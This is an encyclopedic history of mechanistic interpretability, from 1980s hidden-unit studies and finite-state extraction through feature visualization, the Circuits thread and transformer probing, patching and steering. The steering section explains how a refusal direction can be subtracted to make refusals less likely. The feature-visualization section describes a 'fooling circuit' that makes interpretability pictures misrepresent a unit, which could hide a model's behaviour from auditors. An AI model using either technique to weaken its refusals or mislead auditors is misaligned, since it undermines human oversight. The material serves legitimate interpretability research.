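# The history of mechanistic interpretability

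## What mechanistic interpretability studies

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network performs. Researchers use the network's internal numbers as evidence, as well as its answers. They have studied programs that classify photographs and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People build these systems, but nobody can tell from their design how they produce a particular answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

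### Networks, training and the missing source code

A neural network consists of simple units, also called neurons, in layers. Each unit takes the numbers that the previous layer outputs, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so that the unit outputs

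a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A unit's output is called its activation. The word also refers to the whole list of numbers that a layer outputs for a given input. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last layer outputs the answer.

To train a network, a programmer chooses the arrangement of layers, a collection of examples and a measure of error. A program then starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each of them slightly to lower the error. The programmer does not specify which features of the examples the network should detect. Suppose a network must tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels, and every cow in the collection stands on grass and every camel on sand. Weights that respond to the animal's outline would bring the error down to zero, and so would weights that respond to the colour of the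 ground. The programmer would not know which kind training had produced, and testing the network on more photographs of the same sort would not settle it. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by the AI company Anthropic, described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse engineer a neural network's detailed computations, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary back into source code that people can read. In ordinary software, programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the string of machine instructions that the computer runs. Chris Olah, who led much of the field's early work, pointed out in his 2023 talk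 *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that training goes straight from an objective to a finished set of weights, with nothing like source code in between.

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a single neuron or combination of neurons to a variable. The analogy is weaker on whether there is a readable version to recover. A reverse engineer has good reason to expect one for a compiled program, which usually once had source code with variables that a person chose, but nobody has that assurance about a network. Olah writes that success depends on whether activations split into pieces that people can understand one at a time,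 and the analogy can't establish whether they do in actual networks.

### Features and circuits

One example of reading a network's weights comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a unit in its middle layers that responds to cars. They traced the unit's inputs to units in earlier layers, some of which respond to windows and some to wheels. InceptionV1 applies the same weights to every patch of the image, so a connection between two units is a small grid with a weight for each relative position. The grids connecting the window and wheel units to the car unit favour windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom.

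Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window in the upper half adds 2 to the unit's total, a wheel in the lower half adds 2, a window in the lower half subtracts 1, a wheel in the upper half subtracts 1, and the constant is −3. An ordinary car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the unit is active. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the output is zero. A car on its roof gives −1 − 1 − 3 = −5, and the output is again zero. Anyone who sees the five numbers can tell that the unit detects windows above wheels.

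They can do so only if they already know what the earlier units respond to. In the 2023 talk, Olah compared the labels "window" and "wheel" to variable names, and the weights to the instructions that use them. Anyone who doubts a label has to check how the network builds that unit from the previous layer, and if necessary trace it back to the pixels.

A feature usually means a property of the input that a network represents, such as "window", "wheel" or "car". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. For example, a layer that outputs two numbers might have a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Researchers measure how strongly the feature is present by multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. An activation of (3, 4) gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while an activation of (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A single neuron is the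 special case of a direction with one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Researchers have never settled on an exact definition of a feature. Olah disliked defining features as properties that people can name, because a network may represent things humans have no word for. Calling any function of the input a feature seemed no better, since "car or cat" would then qualify as readily as "car". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require that changing a feature also changes the related behaviour.

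Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When Olah and colleagues examined what excites it, they found whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, with no common shape behind them. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Much later work went into sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to separate those directions.

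A circuit is a set of features or components, along with the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The window, wheel and car units form one. Olah and colleagues valued circuits partly because claims about them can be proved wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do.

A saliency map, by contrast, is a popular way of explaining image classifiers that calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours the photograph accordingly. For a picture of a car, the map might light up over the wheels and windows. It would look much the same whether the network requires windows *above* wheels or responds to them in any arrangement. It also describes only one photograph, whereas the weights govern the response to every photograph. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based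 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that popular methods of this kind give explanations that disagree with one another and barely respond to changes in the model they are meant to explain. Such methods still take little compute and are useful for spotting biases, but they show which parts of the input matter without showing what the network does with them.

### The transformer

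Since 2021 the field has mostly studied the transformer, the design behind modern language models. These models predict the next piece of a text. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

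Each layer calculates something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running vector at a token's position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. If hₖ stands for that vector after layer k, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP).

The final vector in the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added, so researchers can ask how much each part of the model contributed directly to an answer. Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes there stays until another layer removes it. If the whole space were rotated and the surrounding weights adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no special reason to expect individual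 coordinates to be meaningful, which is another reason to look for directions.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both write to the residual stream, but they do different jobs. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head divides its attention among only that position and earlier ones, then adds a mixture of what it reads there, weighted by attention. In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the vector at "of" initially contains no information about the Colosseum, and only attention can bring it there. MLP layers work on each position separately. Each neuron compares the residual stream with its incoming weights, much as the car unit compares an image patch with its grid, and adds its own fixed vector in proportion to how well the two match.

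After the last layer, one more set of weights converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

### Probing, patching and steering

In most experiments on activations, researchers read them, replace them or add something to them. To read them, researchers can use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether a property can be predicted from them. A researcher might feed a model several thousand sentences, label each by whether its subject is singular or plural, and record the activation h at one layer. The probe learns weights w and a constant c such that w·h + c is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activation contains information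 about whether the subject is singular or plural, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, a model might continue "The key on the table" with "is" and "The keys on the table" with "are". Two of the numbers in its activation at the last word might both track the subject, with each being −1 when the subject is singular and +1 when it is plural. Suppose the later layers calculate the score of "are" minus the score of "is" as 4 times the first number plus 0 times the second. A probe that reads only the second number will still classify every sentence perfectly. But changing the second number from −1 to +1 in the singular prompt leaves the difference in scores at −4, so the model still writes "is". Changing the first number instead makes the difference +4, and the model writes "are".

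Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. They also warn that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A probe's failure proves little, because the information may be present in a form too complex for the probe to detect.

The overwriting in the example is called activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another to see which of them cause a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved version, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each component shows which ones carry the information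 that changes the answer. Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that lets beginners patch activations with a mouse. In their demonstration, copying the layer-20 activation for the word "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt into the same layer of a Colosseum prompt changes the answer from Rome to Paris.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Researchers can paste activations from the Louvre sentence to trace information about the landmark, from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence to trace the language, or from "The Colosseum is in the country of" to trace which fact the prompt asks for. The older technique of ablation, which sets an activation to zero, disturbs all three at once.

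The direction of patching also affects what it tests. Copying a component's activations from a working run into a failing one tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying them from a failing run into a working one tests whether the behaviour needs it. If a later unit requires signals from both head A and head B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B's signal is still wrong, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either signal is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour and corrupting A alone does not break it. Real models contain something close to this second case, because they have backup heads that become active when others fail, so an important head can look unnecessary. Patching results are guaranteed only for the prompts that the experimenter chose.

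Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations or by setting a feature to a chosen strength. In the first case, the experimenter replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the size of the change. A common way to compute v is to take the average activation over prompts that the model refuses to answer and subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding this v makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. Steering needs no retraining, and it can also test whether the model uses the information a probe finds. In the example of the keys, adding 2 to the first number changes "is" to "are", but adding any amount to the second has no effect.

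A steering vector that works is good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour, because adding the vector may disturb several features at once or act through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. Directions that work on one task or model may also fail on others. Barez and colleagues call a study mechanistic only if it both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them, which excludes studies that only use probes. Other researchers use the word more loosely, and its meaning has long been disputed.

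### The periods of the history

Between 1986 and 2000, researchers studied hidden units, which lie between a network's input and output, in networks small enough to inspect by hand. From 2014 researchers studied image networks, and by 2020 the group around Olah, writing in the online journal *Distill*, had made features and circuits into a research programme. University researchers, largely a separate community, had been probing language models since about 2015. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic applied the circuits approach to transformers, while independent researchers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took up related work. Sparse autoencoders were the dominant method from 2022 to 2024. Since then researchers have compared them with simpler methods and retested the early findings. Since 2025 they have also traced circuits through much larger models, while disagreeing about how complete an understanding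 the field should aim for.

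## Reading the hidden units of early neural networks, 1986 to 2000

People looked inside neural networks long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. In the mid-1980s, back-propagation, a procedure that works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change, made it practical to train networks with hidden units. Nobody assigned those units a meaning, so researchers had to inspect them to learn what they did. Many of these researchers were cognitive scientists who hoped networks would show how a mind might store concepts or grammar.

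### Reading weights by eye

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, with twelve people in each, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Together they gave 104 facts of the form "Victoria, husband, James", using twelve relationships such as husband, aunt and nephew. The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third.

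The input had 24 units for the people and 12 for the relationships, with one unit switched on in each group, so Victoria's input code was no more similar to her husband's than to any of the Italians'. The 24 person units fed six hidden units, and the relationship units fed another six. Above these came a central layer of twelve units, a layer of six, and 24 output units, one per person. Six hidden units were too few to give each of the 24 people a separate one, so training had to find a code in which people shared units.

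After training the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes, Hinton drew the 144 weights from the 24 people to the six hidden units as black and white rectangles, with each Italian directly below the English counterpart. The weights were few enough to take in at a glance. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another represented generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. Most of the units did not distinguish nationality, so counterparts had very similar codes. These properties were implicit in who was related to whom, but the input did not encode them.

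None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's probable explanation was that each relationship already fixes the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the first person is redundant. One of the six relationship units served only to predict the sex of the answer.

Hinton also gave a hypothetical example of how the central layer could use such codes. A unit might become active when the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", and then push the answer towards old people. Hinton called this a micro-inference, and today it would be called part of a circuit. The weights shown were those into the first hidden layer, so there was better evidence for what the units represented than for how later layers combined those representations.

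Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and tested it each time on the remaining four facts. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers is a small sample, but simple association would have done badly on them, because during training the first person in each test fact had appeared only with other answers. In every test case the output also slightly favoured the right person's counterpart in the other family, as one would expect if the network used a shared code for the two families.

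To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that weights which did little to reduce the error faded away. The shrinking also changed what the network learned. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size incur half the penalty of one full weight, since (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. Training therefore sometimes split one job between two near-identical units.

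### Patterns over many units

Hinton's method of reading weights soon became impractical for larger networks. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a network that receives seven letters of text and outputs the speech sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most contributed to more than one regularity, much like the neurons that researchers now call polysemantic.

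Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared patterns of activity across all 80 hidden units. They averaged each unit's activation for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, then used hierarchical clustering to group similar patterns into a tree. The tree completely separated vowels from consonants. They repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different and no unit in one network matched a unit in another, but the trees agreed apart from some details. This is early evidence on universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features and circuits, and it supports the claim for groups of units more than for single units.

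It is less clear how far to trust the lower branches of such a tree. In Sejnowski and Rosenberg's analysis, the vowels divided next by letter, while the consonants grouped more by sound. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, found nearly the reverse: vowels grouped by where in the mouth a speaker forms them, and consonants by their usual spelling. The second study used a different output code, averaged over sounds instead of letter-sound pairs, and measured similarity differently, and any of these differences could explain the change. Rosenberg first took the vowel result as a sign that the network had built a model of the mouth, since nothing in this version's coding of the sounds described tongue positions. He then found that much of the same arrangement was already present in the simple correspondence between vowels and their spellings.

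Averages also hide the order of events, which matters for a network that reads a sentence. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) studied a recurrent network, which receives a copy of its previous hidden activations along with each new word. The network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word in sentences such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" rather than "feeds", it must keep track of the plural "boys" while it processes "Mary chases".

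Elman recorded the 70 activations after every word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the paths along this component separated at the first word, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and came together at the main verb, after which the distinction no longer mattered. The first and third components together separated verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot take one. Plotted on the first and eleventh components, a relative clause traced the same shape as the main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it was shifted again. The pattern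 degraded after about three levels of nesting.

Elman found these directions in activation space without assuming that any single unit stood for anything. The way he chose which components to plot is a weakness, because seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs, and a researcher who looks through enough of them may find an orderly plot by luck. However, Elman reported the clause pattern for every sentence of the same grammatical form, which makes luck a less likely explanation. He did not test whether changing the state along the second component also changed the predicted verb, so the plots, like a probe, do not show whether the network used the information. There is reason to doubt that it did, since the network also kept successive relative clauses distinct in sentences where the prediction did not depend on the distinction.

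### Extracting a finite-state machine

Another group of researchers tried to replace the network with a complete set of rules. They worked with strings from languages that a finite-state machine can recognise. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol. The smallest machine that accepts exactly the strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row has four states and starts in state A.

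| State | What it records | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing yet, or the last symbol was 1 | B | A | yes |
| B | the string ends in one 0 | C | A | yes |
| C | the string ends in two 0s | D | A | yes |
| D | three 0s in a row have occurred | D | D | no |

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, showed that a recurrent network trained on strings from a finite-state grammar can recognise them perfectly. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted the whole automaton from a trained network. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how good the extracted automata were, partly because people in some fields were reluctant to use networks without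 knowing the rules behind their answers.

Their network updates its hidden units by

Sᵢ(t+1) = g(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ Sⱼ(t) Iₖ(t)),

where S is the hidden state, I is the input symbol and g squeezes the sum into the range 0 to 1. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect selects its own set of weights for moving from the current state to the next. One hidden unit gives the verdict, and a value above 0.5 means "accept".

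After training, the hidden states that the network visits tend to form clusters. To find them, Omlin and Giles cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which divides the space of N units into q^N boxes (nine for two units and q = 3). They put the network in its starting state, fed it each symbol in turn and noted which box the new state fell into. If the box was new, they added it to the machine as a state and tried every symbol from there as well. Otherwise, they recorded only the transition. They stopped when every known state had a transition for every symbol, usually long before they had reached all the boxes.

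This first machine is often larger than it needs to be. Two boxes may both represent "the last symbol was 1" and differ only in what came earlier, because recurrent networks tend to retain traces of their history. A standard algorithm merges states that give the same results for every further input. Omlin and Giles started with q = 2 and increased q until the reduced machine classified every training string correctly, then kept that machine.

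In the main test, 25 networks with eight hidden units each were trained on 1,000 strings labelled by a randomly generated ten-state machine. The networks misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.59% of strings of 1,000 symbols, while the machines extracted from them misclassified 0.01% and 0.02% respectively. With only 100 training strings, both the networks and the extracted machines misclassified about 38% of the short strings, so extraction did not make up for too little training data.

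The extracted machine does better on long strings because its states are exact, whereas a trained network's state drifts a little with every symbol. But this also means the machine doesn't quite describe the network. The network is wrong on 4.59% of long strings and the machine on 0.02%, so they must disagree on at least 4.5% of them. Omlin and Giles measured how well the machine matched the grammar. Researchers now also ask about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network itself computes. On long strings, the machine was less faithful to the network than it was accurate about the grammar.

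For networks without loops, other researchers extracted if-then rules from individual units. The rule for the car unit described earlier would be "active if there is a window above and a wheel below, with no window below and no wheel above". The unit has four inputs, so anyone can verify the rule by trying all 16 combinations. A hidden unit in NETtalk can receive 29⁷ different inputs, about 17 billion, which is too many to check one by one.

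Pruning methods tested what a unit did by estimating the effect of removing it. Skeletonization, which Mozer and Smolensky published in 1989, estimated how much the error would rise without each unit and removed the least useful ones. The effects of damage could be hard to interpret, however. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between -0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a version of NETtalk, performance barely changed, although the weights had an average size of 0.8. They concluded that no single unit or connection was essential. In such a network, removing units one at a time may reveal little about what each normally does.

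### One unit or many for each concept

A dispute over where a network stores a concept underlay these methods. In the localist view, each concept has its own unit, and the connections between units represent how concepts are related. Hinton traced the extreme version of this view to a 1972 paper by the physiologist Horace Barlow. In the distributed view, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

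Localist networks are easy to read, and a designer can build one by hand. Elman objected that "one node/one concept" fits badly with language. A sentence can have several subjects, one per clause, and a designer would have to decide in advance how many subject units to provide. Distributed codes also generalise. Corresponding members of Hinton's English and Italian families had similar codes, so what the network learned about one carried over to the other.

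The main argument against distributed codes was that they seemed impossible to analyse. Elman rejected this argument, writing that calling a network's rules "implicit" was "a description of our own failure to understand the mechanism". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that a list of active concepts does not show how they combine, whether the codes were distributed or used one unit per concept. For example, "the dog chases the cat" activates the same concepts as "the cat chases the dog". Hinton proposed using a separate group of units for each role, so that a dog doing the chasing has a different code from a dog being chased. Elman's network developed something similar in training, as its state after a noun depended on whether the noun was a subject or an object.

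Hinton's results suggest that the two sides were partly talking about different concepts. The network represented the person Colin as a pattern over six units, while one unit largely encoded generation. A code can therefore be local for one property and distributed for another, and the properties with their own units may not be the ones a researcher cares about. Researchers returned to the question when they found polysemantic neurons in image networks, and in 2026 they were still arguing over whether neurons are the right unit of analysis.

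### Why the methods stayed small, and what came back

Rosenberg already considered it difficult or impossible to find structure by directly inspecting the units and weights of a network with hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights. The number of boxes in the grid that Omlin and Giles used grows exponentially with the number of units. Cutting the range of each of Elman's 70 units in half would give 2⁷⁰ boxes, or about 10²¹. For a ten-state language with two symbols, a search can avoid most of these by visiting only the boxes the network reaches. But it must still try every symbol from every state, and a language model has tens of thousands of tokens and no short list of states.

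Principal components take little computation even for large networks, but a network can have no more of them than it has units, and they are all at right angles to each other. If a network stores its features in superposition, principal components cannot separate all of those features. The early researchers also knew what to look for because they had drawn the family trees or written the grammar themselves, so they could recognise a generation unit or check an extracted machine against the original. Nobody has a comparable reference for a model trained on the internet.

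Some later researchers knowingly built on this work. Giles co-wrote *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which returned to the same kind of network, motivated by credit scoring and medical diagnosis. According to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders build directly on sparse coding, which neuroscientists and others developed from the mid-1990s. Barez and colleagues write only that the recent search for circuits in language models "resonates" with the extraction of finite-state machines, which claims a similarity but not that one grew out of the other. Skeletonization likewise resembles today's ablation experiments, and Elman's components resemble the directions that researchers now look for in the residual stream, but these similarities alone do not show that the earlier work influenced the later work.

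Rediscovery would not be surprising. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, complain that current work often reinvents methods that language researchers used in the late 2010s, and note that popular guides to the field start their language model reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on those guides would not have found Elman's network either.

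## Features and circuits in image networks, 2014 to 2021

By 2014 the leading networks had millions of weights, which made them far too large to inspect as Hinton and Elman had done. Engineers were training them to sort photographs into the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Images have the advantage that a researcher can often use a picture to show what a unit responds to.

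In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus took the photographs that most strongly activated a unit and traced the activation back through the layers to the pixels responsible. Units in early layers responded to edges and colours, and units in later layers to textures and then to things like dogs' faces. Other researchers generated pictures from scratch to activate a unit strongly, a method Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009. With *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues released free tools for generating such pictures and for watching a network's activations respond to live webcam video. The same year, Google published DeepDream, which alters a photograph to increase all of a layer's activations at once. It became famous for filling clouds with animals.

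The doubts about saliency maps came partly from a 2018 test in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues describe this as part of a cycle in which a method appears, a critical paper exposes its failures, and a better method follows. They then tested feature visualization, on which the group around Olah had based much of its work.

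### How feature visualization works

Training adjusts a network's weights to suit a set of images. Feature visualization, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. A program starts from random noise and calculates, for every pixel, how much a slight change would raise the activation of a chosen unit. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

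x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where x is the image, a is the activation and η sets the size of the step. After 2,560 steps, in most of the published pictures, the image shows something that strongly activates the unit.

The researcher can choose other quantities for a. Setting a to the sum of the squared activations in a layer gives DeepDream. For visualising a category such as "dog", "Feature Visualization" recommends the network's raw score for the category over its probability, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to lower the scores of the other categories.

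Searching a collection for photographs that activate a neuron is simpler than generating images, but it can mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, so a researcher might think that it detects clocks. Generated images help separate what causes the activation from what often appears alongside the cause.

Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit produces mostly fine-grained noise, which activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought this noise was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered, often invisibly, to make a network misclassify them. Much of the technique therefore consists of regularisers, which keep the image closer to something natural.

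One kind of regulariser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternates between black and white has nine jumps, while a row with one clean edge has one, so the penalty suppresses noise much more than real edges, though it weakens those somewhat too. Another kind randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step. This prevents patterns that work only when every pixel is in the right place, since a shift of a few pixels would ruin them but leave a dog's snout recognisable. The published pictures were made with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5%.

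A third option is to generate the image with another network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but researchers can't be sure whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator.

"Feature Visualization" also changed the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. It described the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, scaled to have equal energy, and separated colours that usually vary together. The pictures improved and appeared sooner, but it was unclear whether the change only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

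A single picture may show only part of what activates a unit. For one neuron, the program produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had a furry texture. The photographs that activated the neuron included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For the polysemantic neuron described earlier, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Random combinations of neurons also often gave interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons, and the researchers said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful combinations.

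*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and others, combined these pictures with methods that trace which units influenced an answer, so a reader saw, for example, a picture of a floppy ear instead of a unit's number. Activation atlases, which Shan Carter and colleagues introduced in 2019, visualise combinations of units active together. To make one, researchers collect activations from many photographs, arrange them on a map with similar ones close together, and generate a picture for the average activation in each region.

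### Tests of feature visualization

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change the picture it produces for a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They built a "fooling circuit" into InceptionV1 and showed that feature visualization is unreliable by this definition.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, which is easy because feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. With a very large constant k, the circuit amounts to

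B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut. The team scrambled the visualizations for the whole last layer the same way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

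Another method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units with thresholds too high for photographs to reach, so these units controlled the result only during visualization. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

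These experiments show that a company could hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on the pictures, although the researchers thought this might rarely be a realistic threat. They also looked for a similar problem in networks that nobody had tampered with. If a picture of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. The researchers compared the units activated by visualizations with those activated by photographs from the same category and from different ones, and found that visualizations mostly take different paths through the network from natural images. They also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network. They still considered the pictures useful for studying what units represent, and the results do not rule out using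 them to form hypotheses to test with other experiments.

Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to make sense of feature visualizations. One of these, by Judy Borowski and colleagues in 2021, found that natural example images explained units' activations better than feature visualizations did. Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), concluded that increasing scale had not by itself made vision models easier to interpret.

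### *Distill* and OpenAI's Clarity team

*Feature Visualization* appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that began in March 2017 with support from Google, OpenAI and others. Olah was one of its editors. The founders thought explanations and interactive diagrams were valuable research contributions that universities and other institutions did not take seriously, and they hoped a peer-reviewed journal would change this. Articles often came with notebooks, web pages in which readers could run the code. *Distill* reported in 2018 that more than 6,000 people had opened them, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles.

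*Feature Visualization* came out of work at Google. Olah and Ludwig Schubert later moved to OpenAI, where Olah's group became the Clarity team. In 2018 Olah began trying to explain neurons by the weights leading into them. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata extended the work to more neurons and larger circuits, while Michael Petrov and Schubert built much of the software. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a public catalogue of pictures of what individual neurons respond to (described in The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*).

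### The Circuits thread and its three claims

The team published most of its results in the Circuits thread, a series of nine short articles that *Distill* ran from March 2020 to April 2021. The plan, as *Distill* described it, was to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, since its roughly 10,000 neurons were "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Anyone could join the discussion on an open chat channel. According to Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active and about ten of them researchers working on circuits projects.

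The opening article, *Zoom In*, made three claims. The first was that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can understand just as rigorously. The third was that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

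Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and said strong versions were worth stating even if some turned out false. They compared them with three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong. Researchers have since tested all three claims about networks, with mixed results.

Researchers at the time already disagreed about whether neurons in image networks detect meaningful features. Some took for granted that they do. Others had evidence that the networks rely mainly on texture or on patterns too faint for people to see, and that apparently meaningful neurons were misleading. For example, a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads might only detect a kind of fur found on heads.

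### Ten curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tried to establish whether one small family of neurons detects curves. The family has ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each responding to curves in a particular orientation. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curve detectors fall between the two. Artificial curves are also easy to draw for testing.

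Feature visualization produced curves for all of the neurons, even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from one another. The team then examined one neuron, 3b:379, on ImageNet photographs, where it was active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sampled images from every level of activation and, without seeing the activations, sorted more than 800 of them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. When the neuron was strongly active, the image almost always contained a curve. But strong activations were very rare, and many of the images that activated the neuron weakly seemed to have no curve at all.

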